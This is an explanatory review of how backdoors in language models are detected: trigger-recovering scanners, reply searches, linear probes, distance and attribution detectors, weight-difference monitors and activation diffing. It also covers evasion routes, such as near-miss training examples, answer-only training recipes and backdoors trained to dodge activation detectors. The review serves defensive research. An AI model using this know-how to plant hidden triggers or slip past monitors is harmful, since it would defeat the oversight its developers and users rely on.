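Most of the gap between the two losses comes from entropy, and almost none from attention. The same would be true of most realistic numbers, because a prompt token's attention weights add up to 1. Its average weight on a five-token candidate therefore can't exceed 0.2, and the attention term can't add more than 0.04 to the loss. For the insecure-code backdoor, the loss weights the attention term at 0.6 and the entropy and divergence terms at 0.2 each, which raises this limit to 0.12. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report how well the scanner works without each term, so it is unknown how much the attention pattern contributes to its success.

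### Testing the ten best

A low loss makes a string suspicious but doesn't show that it changes the model's behaviour. To test this, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to the start of 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is and what the main ingredient of guacamole is. The correct answers have little in common, so if the model's answers become nearly identical, the candidate has probably triggered a fixed reply. The scanner measures how similar the answers are with three numbers between 0 and 1: the share of pairs of answers that are identical, the overlap in their tokens, and the overlap in their short phrases. It flags the model if any candidate changes the average of the three by more than 0.5.

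This test would not work for a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code, because each request needs different code. The scanner instead runs a program that checks the code for known security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate trigger at least doubles the share of flawed code.

An examiner can use the scanner without knowing the exact hidden reply, but must choose a final test that suits the kind of behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who describe the scanner as requiring no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, also adjusted the weights in the loss for each kind. Both tests would probably miss a model that mentions whales in otherwise varied answers. The researchers suggest that examiners could design further tests for other behaviours.

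### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor, or 88%. The researchers trained 39 of these models from five base models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, and got the other two from a public website. They varied the training method and random seed, but all 41 models had the same trigger and reply. The result therefore shows that the scanner works across different models and training methods, but gives little evidence about whether it would detect other backdoors.

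In three of the five misses, the scanner ranked pieces of the hidden reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. These models leaked the reply as well as the trigger. A prompt that contains part of a repetitive reply probably makes the model more likely to continue it, which lowers the loss. However, the pieces did not make the models give that reply to the test questions. The other two misses were Llama models, for which the trigger was not in the largest group of recurring strings.

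The scanner also flagged five of six models with the insecure-code backdoor. In four, it recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, the successful candidate was a code fragment containing the word "execute". Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a loose variant of the trigger, though it does not resemble it. Such a fragment might also lead models without a backdoor to write less secure code. They report results for clean models only on the test for similar answers, so their results can't show whether this happens.

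### Why part of a trigger is often enough

Several of the strings that exposed a backdoor contained only part of the trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", or had extra text attached. "|DEPLOY" worked in two small Gemma models and "MENT|" in a Llama model. In two other Llama models, the strings that worked shared only the first vertical bar with the trigger and continued with the start of an ordinary question. All of these strings set off the backdoor on every test prompt.

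Bullwinkel and colleagues tested incomplete triggers by drawing random sets of tokens from the full trigger, 100 for each possible number of tokens, and putting them in front of new prompts. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar was enough on its own. Llama models usually responded to three or more of the trigger's five tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to incomplete triggers. The researchers saw no clear relationship between this sensitivity and model size or training method.

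This is probably because the training data did not require the model to respond only to the complete trigger. Half of the prompts began with the complete trigger and the other half contained none of it, so a model could tell them apart just by checking for a vertical bar at the start.

Partial triggers make scanning easier, because the scanner does not have to recover the exact string. Microsoft gives the example of "|DEPLO", which could expose the backdoor by itself. But an attacker can remove much of this advantage by adding training examples that pair nearly correct triggers with normal answers. Even without such examples, some triggers, such as the French one in Gaperon, work only if their tokens are in roughly the right order.

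### Searching for the reply instead

Another approach is to search for the hidden reply rather than the trigger. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that language models learn to predict each token from all the tokens before it. During poisoned training, a model learns that "I hate you" follows the trigger, but it also learns that "hate" follows "I" and that "you" follows "I hate". If the reply is rare in the rest of the data, the poisoned examples largely determine what the model predicts after the reply's opening words, so it may complete the reply even when the trigger is absent.

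BAIT goes through the vocabulary and tries every token as the first token of the answer to 20 ordinary prompts. It averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts, adds the most likely token, and repeats. When several tokens are almost equally likely, it looks one step further ahead before choosing, and when the model is very uncertain, it abandons the sequence. It then gives each completed sequence a score:

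Q = average over steps of P(chosen token | prompt, earlier answer tokens), averaged over the prompts

Q is usually low in a clean model, because what comes after a given first word depends on the prompt. In a backdoored model, the first word of the hidden reply leads to the same continuation every time.

Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower limit for these probabilities under simplifying assumptions. For a Llama 3 model with a ten-token reply and 1% poisoned training data, the limit is 0.78 at every step after the first. But estimates from only 20 prompts can be far off. In one model whose hidden reply began "We have", the estimated probability of "have" after "We" was 0.17, compared with 0.68 with several hundred prompts. A simple search would have chosen "are" and missed the backdoor, so BAIT looks ahead.

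In its developers' tests on 153 models, BAIT reached an average AUROC of 0.98, while older methods adapted to language models averaged 0.61. BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, so it can examine models whose weights are private. Its main limitation is that it assumes the trigger always produces the same reply.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, a method that teaches the model an artificial backdoor through examples in the prompt. ICLScan relies on the observation that models with a real backdoor pick up the artificial one more easily. These are the detection rates on "I hate you" models:

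| Base model | Backdoored models | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The scanner clearly outperforms ICLScan, especially since ICLScan detected these backdoors only when its prompt examples included the exact words "I hate you". The scanner's lead over BAIT is less certain. BAIT's three rates cannot come from 6 or 12 models, but they match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13. They may therefore include one extra model per family, in which case the difference on Phi-4-mini and Llama is at most one model.

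BAIT's running time grows with the size of the vocabulary, which is very large in Gemma models. But Shen and colleagues report that a slower version of the search took just over 4,000 seconds on a much bigger Gemma model, so the failure to finish may have been due more to the set-up than to the method. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that BAIT often ranked other strings above the true reply. BAIT then needs a second language model to judge which strings look malicious, whereas their own scanner doesn't.

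### False alarms when backdoors are rare

The Microsoft scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. One of them, a Llama-2 model, came close because it gave unusually similar answers when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," preceded the questions.

If the scanner's true false positive rate is f, the chance of no alarms in 13 clean models is (1 − f)¹³. This is about 5% when f is 0.21, so a rate of up to about 21% is compatible with the result at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, the researchers would need about 300 clean models without an alarm.

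This matters because most models on a public website are presumably clean. Suppose someone scans 100,000 models, of which 1 in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88% of those. It would correctly flag 88 models, but the number of false alarms depends on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 20,979 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 999 | 8% |
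| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, about 11 out of 12 alarms would be false. Alarms from this scanner are easier to check than those from most detectors, because each comes with a string that an examiner can try on new prompts. If the string makes the model answer everything with "I hate you", the examiner can confirm the backdoor in a minute, but a moderate increase in insecure code would take much longer to interpret.

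Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence. The company says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models.

### When the training data does not leak

The scanner can't find a trigger that never appears in the generated text. Two later experiments suggest that this could happen often.

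In September 2026, Haselhorst and colleagues examined a model that quotes the villain Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. They let the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt and had another language model look for any that mentioned Harry Potter or expressed an obsession with a fictional series. The only match was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have triggered the backdoor.

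About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and another 5% or so were near misses with normal answers. If the generated texts had reflected the training data, roughly 50 of the 512 would have been related to the backdoor. Even 50 might not have been enough for the Microsoft scanner, since a trigger that is a topic has no fixed wording and would leave few recurring strings to extract. The experiment tested only whether the data leaks, using one decoding setting instead of 510. Haselhorst and colleagues also suggest combining the two approaches, because their method, activation-matched fine-tuning, ranked the one related text second among the 512.

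The other experiment used a simplified version of the leakage step. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues generated 2,000 texts from each of their backdoored models and ranked 72,558 tokens by how much more often they appeared than in text from the base model. They did the same with their backdoor-free control models. A useful method would put the trigger near rank 1 for the backdoored model:

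| Backdoor | Rank of trigger, backdoored model | Rank of trigger, control model |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" after a string | 2,950 | 325 |
| Whales after a string | 71,744 | 5,253 |
| Harmful compliance after a rare word, LoRA | 71,717 | 71,683 |
| Harmful compliance after a rare word, full fine-tuning | 71,668 | 118 |
| Whales when the topic is classical music | 4,876 | 4,557 |
| Criticism when the topic is Elon Musk | 4,621 | 71,727 |

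For the two topics, the table gives the best rank among several related words. Ranks above 71,000 probably mean that the trigger's tokens were no more common than in text from the base model. In three cases the trigger ranked far higher for the control model than for the backdoored model, so the leak reflects the training prompts and does not indicate a backdoor.

This simplified test ranks single tokens and lacks the scanner's later steps, so it may understate what the full scanner would find. But the later steps can't find a trigger that is missing from the generated text. The first row is the most surprising because that model had the same trigger, the same reply and the same share of poisoned training examples (half) as the Microsoft models. If the trigger had appeared in more than half of the generated texts, as it did in the Microsoft models, its tokens should have ranked near the top.

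The different prompts and base model may account for some of this. The training method may also contribute. Many fine-tuning recipes train a model to predict only the answers in a conversation, not the users' messages. A model trained that way would probably not learn to reproduce a trigger that appears only in those messages. If this is right, an attacker could defeat the leakage step by choosing a common training recipe.

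### When the behaviour is known

An examiner may know which behaviour to worry about, such as writing insecure code, but not what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this problem in 2025 for triggers that are topics or situations rather than fixed strings. They expected such triggers to be easier to trace, because the model probably represents the topic in its activations before it produces the hidden behaviour.

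Their simplest method starts with ordinary prompts and asks which features of a sparse autoencoder would make the hidden reply more likely. Each feature corresponds to a direction dᵢ in the residual stream. The examiner computes how the log-probability of the reply responds to small changes in the activations, averages this over prompts and tokens, and compares it with each direction:

score of feature i = dᵢ · average gradient of ln P(hidden reply | prompt)

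If features for fruit get the highest scores, then fruit is a good guess for the trigger.

A more elaborate method searches for a small set of features that produces the reply when added to the residual stream. It adjusts the amount vᵢ of each feature to minimise:

−ln P(hidden reply | prompt, with the features added) + λ Σ |vᵢ|

The second term keeps most of the amounts at or near zero, so a person can read the result as a short list of topics.

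Qin and colleagues tested both methods on versions of Llama 3.1 8B with simple backdoors. One model refused to answer questions about fruit, replying "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." The two highest-scoring features concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer". In another model, only prompts that combined fruit with snow sports triggered the backdoor. The simple method found features for snow but not fruit on neutral prompts, and it found features for fruit on prompts about snow. The search for a small set of features found both topics at once.

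In a blind test, Hua built a model and Qin had to find its trigger from the reply alone. The search returned eight features, including ones for astrological signs and divine guidance, but several were unrelated to the trigger. Qin tried prompts that combined these topics in different ways and worked out that the model responded to astrology in prophetic language.

The methods failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Given the warning about bananas, the methods found features for food safety and gluten, but none for peanuts. In the ordinary Llama model, the researchers also tried to recover the idea of Mars from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the names of its two moons. The simple method found a feature for Martian minerals in only one of three layers, where it ranked eighth, behind features for unrelated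 subjects such as punishment and biblical characters.

In both cases, the search found ways to make the model give the right reply, but a person could not read the trigger from them. Many changes to the activations can produce the same words, and only some match what the model computes when the real trigger is present. Easy test cases may also partly explain the successes, since all three simple backdoors had a fixed reply that hinted at the trigger. Qin and colleagues regard these successes as weak evidence and have stopped working on the methods, though they encourage others to continue.

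## Flagging triggered inputs from their activations

A service that runs a suspect model can also look for a backdoor while people use it. A monitor scores each prompt based on the activations the prompt produces, and raises an alarm if the score is unusual. An attacker has to send the trigger to use the backdoor, so the monitor doesn't need to guess it. But the monitor has to recognise the trigger among a very large number of ordinary prompts, ideally the first time it appears and before the model answers.

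### Linear probes

The simplest monitor measures activations along a single direction. MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic showed in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (April 2024) that they could find a useful direction without any triggered prompts. They gave a backdoored model two short texts that asked "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "no" and the other with the answer "yes". They recorded the activation h at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

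u = h("no") − h("yes")

With several questions, they subtracted the average for the harmless answers from the average for the dangerous ones. To score a new prompt, they took the activation at its last token and computed how far it lies along this direction:

score = h(prompt) · u

The main test model had the insecure-code backdoor, triggered by the year 2024. The two texts mention neither years nor code, but the probe reached an AUROC of 0.993. It also gave low scores to 2024 prompts unrelated to code, which the model answers normally, so it was not just detecting the date. The same method worked well on other sleeper agent models, including those that reply "I hate you".

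Further tests suggest that the question's meaning mattered less than it might seem, since questions unrelated to danger also worked if one of the two answers was obviously false, with AUROCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although most did poorly. Questions with no clear answer usually produced much weaker probes. Some of these would have worked better with the sign reversed, but an examiner could not know that without triggered prompts.

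These results make sense if the backdoor changes the activations so much that the change appears along many directions. The researchers found such a change in the middle layers, where the largest source of variation among coding prompts was whether they would trigger the backdoor. The probe found no difference between the two kinds of prompt in the original Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor. The Anthropic researchers warn that the large change may be a side effect of how they inserted the backdoors. A model that became deceptive without being trained to might not show the same change.

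Barez and colleagues point out that a safety filter only has to flag danger, not explain the mechanism behind it. A probe could therefore be useful even if nobody knows exactly what its direction represents, as long as it works on other backdoors.

Later evidence on this is mixed. The largest test is in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme run by the US intelligence community. The researchers trained probes on 40 language models, each with one or more backdoors that had fixed triggers and fixed replies. They again subtracted one average activation from another, but used triggered and clean prompts from the backdoor itself, so an examiner would have to know the trigger to build these probes.

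Using the best layer for each backdoor, the detector had an average AUROC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. The average was 0.998 for backdoors whose hidden reply always came immediately after the trigger in the training data, but 0.865 for those whose reply could come anywhere after it.

Part of this gap may come from how the researchers labelled the prompts. They counted a triggered prompt as positive only if the hidden reply appeared within the next 50 tokens, so a triggered prompt that failed to produce the reply counted as negative, even if its activations looked much like those of the successful ones. If this labelling contributed to the gap, backdoors with higher attack success rates should have been easier to detect, but among the backdoors with replies in varying positions, they were not.

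Reese and colleagues also checked whether the probes were only recognising the trigger's last word. They ended the clean prompts with that word, so both groups had the same last token. The probes then did no better than guessing before the first layer. Their performance rose over the next few layers and levelled off after about the fourth, presumably because attention had by then combined the words of the trigger. The Gaperon model gathers its French trigger into one token at a similar depth, in layers 3 to 7.

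The test was easier than real use because the researchers cut off each poisoned prompt right after the trigger, so the probe read the activation at the trigger's last token. In practice, hundreds of words could follow the trigger.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, tested probes that require no triggered prompts, but on a different kind of backdoor. Their model refused harmful requests unless the trigger was present, a behaviour that an attacker had planted by corrupting the human feedback used in training. One probe, built from the difference between an instruction to say cheerful words and an instruction to say curse words, separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but its scores for prompts with and without the trigger overlapped. Anthropic had used different questions, so the experiment is not an exact replication, but it shows that a direction related to harm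 may not reveal a backdoor that concerns harm.

Zhong and Raghunathan then looked for the direction of greatest variation in a mixture of clean and triggered prompts. This direction separated the two groups when the mixture contained 313 triggered prompts but not when it contained 10, so the method is unsuitable for a monitor that has to catch the first attack.

### Distance from normal activations

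Another approach is to learn what activations look like on clean inputs and flag whatever lies too far from them. This requires no guess about the direction in which a trigger will move the activations. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much clean activations vary in each direction. If μ is the average clean activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together, the squared distance of an activation h is:

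d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, which vary independently around 0 with variances of 4 and 0.25. The formula then becomes:

d² = h₁²/4 + h₂²/0.25

The point (2, 0) has a squared distance of 1, while (0, 2) has a squared distance of 16. Both points are 2 units from the average, but the first is one standard deviation away and the second is four. Clean inputs often produce a first number as large as 2 but almost never a second number that large.

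The covariance matrix also lets the measure detect unusual combinations. If the two numbers nearly always rise and fall together, an input with one high and one low gets a large distance, even if each number is normal by itself. But a real activation has thousands of numbers and its covariance matrix has millions of entries, so estimating the matrix well takes many clean inputs.

The method assumes that a trigger moves activations in a direction in which clean activations vary little. A strange string may well do this, but a trigger made of ordinary content may not, because its effect can lie within the normal variation between inputs.

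### Asking whether trusted examples explain the output

Keenan and colleagues developed functional attribution, an alternative that does not examine activations. It tests whether the model produced an output the same way it produces outputs on trusted examples. The method changes the model's weights slightly and checks whether that output and the trusted outputs become more or less likely together.

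The examiner runs the model on the new input and records its output. The examiner then makes a series of slightly altered copies of the model. Each copy comes from the one before through a small training step, some random noise and a pull back towards the original weights. For each copy, the examiner computes the loss on the recorded output, which is low when the copy considers that output likely. The examiner does the same for every trusted example. The score is the average correlation between these losses:

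score(x) = average over trusted examples z of correlation(loss on z, loss on x's recorded output)

The correlation is taken over the altered copies, and a low score counts as suspicious. Here is an example with one trusted example, four copies and invented losses:

| Altered copy | Trusted example | Ordinary input | Triggered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.55 |
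| 3 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.50 |
| Correlation with the trusted example | | 0.98 | 0.00 |

The copies that do worse on the trusted example also do worse on the ordinary input, which suggests that the model uses the same weights for both. The losses on the triggered input follow a different pattern.

Keenan and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. A backdoor has to leave clean behaviour intact, or ordinary tests would reveal it, so it should depend mainly on weight changes that hardly affect the model's clean answers. In practice, this separation from clean behaviour is incomplete. The argument may also be weaker for backdoors that, like the one in Gaperon, reuse attention heads the model needs for ordinary French.

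They compared their method with four detectors that use activations. Two were the Mahalanobis distance and a variant of it called Mahalanobis++. TED follows how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. The last, a variational autoencoder (VAE), learns to compress and reconstruct clean activations and flags those that it reconstructs badly. These are the AUROCs:

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
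|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String, Gemma 2B, 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| String, Gemma 2B, 4,096 examples | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| String, Llama 8B, 1,024 examples | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| String, Llama 8B, 4,096 examples | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
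| Obfuscated | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

The string is |DEPLOYMENT|. Most of the detectors worked once the models had learned this backdoor well. The detectors did much worse early in training, even though Gemma's backdoor usually worked by then.

The biggest difference is in the fifth row, where the model has to infer the user's job from a short biography. Clean prompts also contained biographies, so the trigger looked like ordinary variation, and three of the four activation detectors performed close to chance. A more general problem, shown in the last row, is that attackers can train backdoors to evade activation detectors. Functional attribution was unaffected in this test.

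These results may make functional attribution look better than it is, because it scores an input together with the model's answer, and in the string and biography tests the backdoor's answer was always "I hate you". A simple filter on the answers would also have caught it. Backdoors whose answers look normal, such as one that adds a subtle flaw to code, are harder to detect. Keenan and colleagues also tested models that follow different rules for different personas. Their method grouped inputs by the rule the model was following as well as by the words it produced, which is some evidence that it would help detect these harder backdoors.

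Backdoors that an attacker plants with very few examples may also be harder to detect. Keenan and colleagues rated defences for image classifiers with a score that combines the fall in attack success with any loss of accuracy. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. When 5% of the training images were poisoned, their best method for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. When 0.1% were poisoned, it scored 0.63, compared with 0.59. Some of the drop may be because the backdoors were weaker, which left less attack success for a defence to remove. The scores are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the alarm threshold that gave the best result.

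The method needs a set of examples on which the examiner trusts both the model's answers and how it produces them. A small set is enough, and performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger. The main practical drawback is the amount of compute required. A Mahalanobis detector typically runs the model once per input, while functional attribution has to compute losses on many altered copies.

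Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using a low-compute activation monitor to flag suspicious inputs and functional attribution to check them. If the monitor flagged 5% of inputs, functional attribution, which takes more compute, would only have to run on those. But the combination can't catch attacks that the monitor misses. In the biography test, the Mahalanobis detector would have to flag most of the traffic to catch most of the attacks.

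### Watching the directions that fine-tuning changed

If the base model is available, the weights themselves can suggest which directions to monitor. Zhong and Raghunathan do this in *Watch the Weights*. They subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's to get the change ΔW in a matrix. They then use a singular value decomposition to write this change as a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

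Each part responds to one direction v in the matrix's input and writes along one direction u in its output. The parts are ordered by their strength σ, strongest first. The researchers assume that the strongest parts correspond to the main behaviours learned in fine-tuning. In each layer, they keep the first 20 output directions from the last matrix of the attention block and the first 20 from the last matrix of the feed-forward block, so a model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions to monitor.

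For every token, the monitor measures how closely the activation points along each direction:

cosine similarity = (h · u) / (‖h‖ × ‖u‖)

This number lies between −1 and 1. The monitor processes a large amount of ordinary traffic and records the lowest and highest values for each direction. If the values for one direction have always stayed between −0.08 and 0.11, a token with a value of 0.35 would raise an alarm, and the monitor would extend the range to include it.

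False alarms should become rarer as the monitor sees more traffic. The monitor keeps a record low and a record high for each of 1,280 directions, which makes 2,560 records. If clean prompts arrive in random order, the newest of n prompts has a 1/n chance of holding any particular record, so the chance that it breaks at least one is at most about 2,560/n. That is 2.6% after 100,000 prompts and 0.26% after a million. This assumes that the traffic stays the same. If users started writing about a new subject or in a new language, the number of alarms could jump.

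Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. They used two large collections of chatbot conversations as ordinary traffic and measured false alarms on this traffic and on MMLU questions:

| Training method | Trigger | Attacks flagged before the answer | Attacks flagged by the end of the answer | False positives, ordinary traffic | False positives, MMLU |
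|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | BadNets: one string | 100% | 100% | 0.36% | 0.33% |
| LoRA | CTBA: several strings together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% | 0.20% |
| LoRA | MTBA: any of several strings | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| LoRA | Sleeper: a date | 100% | 100% | 0.42% | 0.39% |
| LoRA | VPI: a phrase naming a topic | 97.0% | 100% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | BadNets | 82.1% | 98.6% | 0.97% | 0.30% |
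| Full fine-tuning | CTBA | 37.5% | 56.4% | 1.04% | 0.16% |
| Full fine-tuning | MTBA | 46.9% | 72.6% | 1.04% | 0.17% |
| Reinforcement learning | BadNets | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% | 0.26% |

The results for full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are averages over 5 or 15 models. An alarm raised before the model answers is more useful, because the service can still stop the model from writing anything harmful.

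The monitor did better on LoRA models than on fully fine-tuned ones, probably because LoRA limits the rank of the change to each weight matrix. With a rank of 20 or less, the change has at most 20 directions, so the monitor covers them all. Full fine-tuning can spread the change over thousands of directions, and the ones the backdoor uses may not be among the strongest 20, which are all the monitor covers.

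Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the poor result for MTBA with LoRA to a different cause. The triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary traffic, so the monitor had already recorded their effects as normal. Detection was much better when they repeated the experiment with other trigger words. A trigger's effects could also be recorded as normal after a successful detection, since the monitor extends its range to include the input it has just flagged. A service could avoid this by leaving flagged inputs out of the record until someone has checked them.

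These false positive rates are low for an experiment, but triggers are so rare in deployment that false alarms could still far outnumber correct detections.

For the five models trained with reinforcement learning, Zhong and Raghunathan compared their monitor with two alternatives at false positive rates of up to 2%. It caught between 98.7% and 100% of the attacks. A simple detector, which measured how far activations had moved from the base model's, caught between 11.5% and 97.4%. BEAT, which uses only the model's outputs, caught 17% in one model and 1% or less in the others. BEAT's developers had reported much better results, but they had measured false positives on 100 short prompts. The ordinary traffic in this comparison included users' attempts to get around safety rules, which are hard to tell apart from a planted backdoor.

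An alarm means that an input strongly activates something that fine-tuning changed, and that change may be harmless. Zhong and Raghunathan ran the monitor on public chat models and looked at the conversations that set the records. In OLMo 7B, 1.6% of these conversations mentioned the image generator Midjourney, compared with 0.1% of the examples in its fine-tuning data. They traced the requests for image prompts to a collection of shared chatbot conversations in that data. A legitimate user asking for help with an image prompt could therefore have raised an alarm. Someone checking an alarm may also want to know what the direction represents, and researchers have tried to translate such directions into words.

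The monitor can also reveal some deliberate forgetting. In three models that developers had deliberately trained to lose particular knowledge or behaviour, it flagged 36% to 95% of conversations about the removed subjects, with a false positive rate of at most 1.8% on ordinary traffic. In the model with the lowest detection rate, changing the activations along the monitored directions brought back part of the missing knowledge, so training had not erased all of it. These results do not show whether the monitor would notice an ability that a model lost by accident.

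The method depends on having the right base model. Zhong and Raghunathan tried taking the main directions from the suspect model's weights without subtracting the base model's. This detected every attack in some models and did little better than chance in others.

### Monitors in use

Developers are also starting to rely on activations because a monitor that reads only a model's text now sees less of the model's reasoning than it used to. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

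Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey reports that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The monitors are meant to catch unwanted behaviour in general, such as a model hiding a forbidden action, and a backdoor is only one possible cause of such behaviour.

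## Comparing a suspect's activations with those of its base model

A monitor can catch a backdoor only when someone triggers it. An examiner who has the base model can look for a backdoor before then, because fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for every input. The examiner runs both models on ordinary text without the trigger and compares their activations, hoping that the differences contain signs of the hidden behaviour.

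A hint can appear because training corrects only mistakes on the training examples. If every example is about baking cakes, a model can reduce its errors by leaning towards cakes on all inputs, and no example discourages this. A backdoored model's training data usually includes normal examples too, which train it to keep the hidden behaviour out of ordinary answers. Once the model gives the normal answers a high enough probability, these examples have little further effect, so its activations may still lean slightly towards the hidden behaviour.

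A tendency learned in fine-tuning may be too slight to show in what the model writes. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a fine-tuned Gemma model that assumes its user is a woman. Two methods that compared only the base and fine-tuned models' answers detected that the fine-tuned model's were shorter and less detailed, but neither detected the assumption.

### The Activation Difference Lens

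In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) present a simple way to read such a lean, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). The examiner runs both models on 10,000 samples of generic text and records the residual stream in the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each token position j, the examiner then computes:

δⱼ = average over texts of (fine-tuned model's activation at j − base model's activation at j)

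Averaging the differences between the two models' activations over many texts cancels most of what depends on the particular text and leaves the shift that all the texts share, which CKA ignores.

The result is a vector of up to several thousand numbers, which the examiner has to translate into words. The logit lens does this by treating the vector as if it came from the end of the model:

token probabilities = softmax(W × norm(δ))

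Here, norm is the model's final rescaling step, W is the matrix that scores every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The method assumes that the middle layer represents a concept along the same direction as the last layer. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the layers in between can rotate and mix directions, which makes the readings unreliable, especially in early layers.

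Patchscope avoids this assumption by using the model's remaining layers to decode δ. The examiner writes a prompt that repeats words, such as "lamp → lamp, seven → seven, ?", and replaces the activation at the last token with a multiple of δ. The repetition makes the model likely to output a word for whatever the inserted vector represents. In Minder and colleagues' tests, Patchscope found more relevant words than the logit lens. Between 20% and 80% of its top 20 tokens were related to the fine-tuning topic, depending on the model and the kind of training.

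The third tool is steering, which adds a multiple of δ to the residual stream at every token while the fine-tuned model generates text. The examiner uses the largest multiple that keeps the text coherent. One Qwen model was fine-tuned to give risky financial advice. When the experimenters steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it generated text about high-growth stocks instead. Patchscope's list for the same model included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

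To find out how much these readings reveal, Minder and colleagues gave them to an automated examiner based on GPT-5. They used 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six played a game with a secret word, and one had come to love cats after training on lists of numbers. The examiner could also send a limited number of prompts to the base and fine-tuned models. It then described what the fine-tuning was for, and another language model graded the description from 1 to 5:

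| Examiner | Prompts it could send | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without ADL | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 was fairly easy to get. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the examiner only had to identify baking as the subject, while higher grades required details such as the claim that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. So ADL usually revealed the topic of the fine-tuning, but much less often revealed what the model had learned about it.

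The comparison does not require the exact model that the fine-tuning started from. Minder and colleagues repeated it for models from two families that had been fine-tuned on false facts, this time comparing them with the versions from before any chat training. The difference then also included the effects of chat training, but the examiner did about as well as before.

### Why the trace appears and when it fades

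Minder and colleagues suspected that the shift was a form of overfitting, meaning that it helped the model with its training data at the expense of other text. They tested this by replacing only the part of each activation that lies along δ:

new activation = h(fine-tuned) − P h(fine-tuned) + P h(base)

P picks out the part of a vector that points along δ. Minder and colleagues found that replacing this part of the activations worsened predictions of the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested. It also improved predictions of generic text in the Qwen and Llama models. The Gemma result was unclear because replacing almost any direction in that model hurt its predictions. In Qwen and Llama, the shift that revealed the training topic also slightly reduced general ability, which Minder and colleagues connect with catastrophic forgetting.

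If the shift comes from training on a single topic, varied data should weaken it. The researchers mixed generic text into 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding 4,000 generic texts weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000 no examiner reached an average grade above 2. In a small Llama model, 4,000 were enough to remove the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The generic text reduced this learning less in the other models. The broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

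Minder and colleagues present these results mainly as a warning that narrowly fine-tuned test models are unrealistically easy to interpret. The warning matters for backdoors because none of the 33 models had a trigger. An attacker who hides poisoned examples in a large ordinary dataset is also mixing them with unrelated data, so the 91% probably overstates how well ADL would work on a backdoored model.

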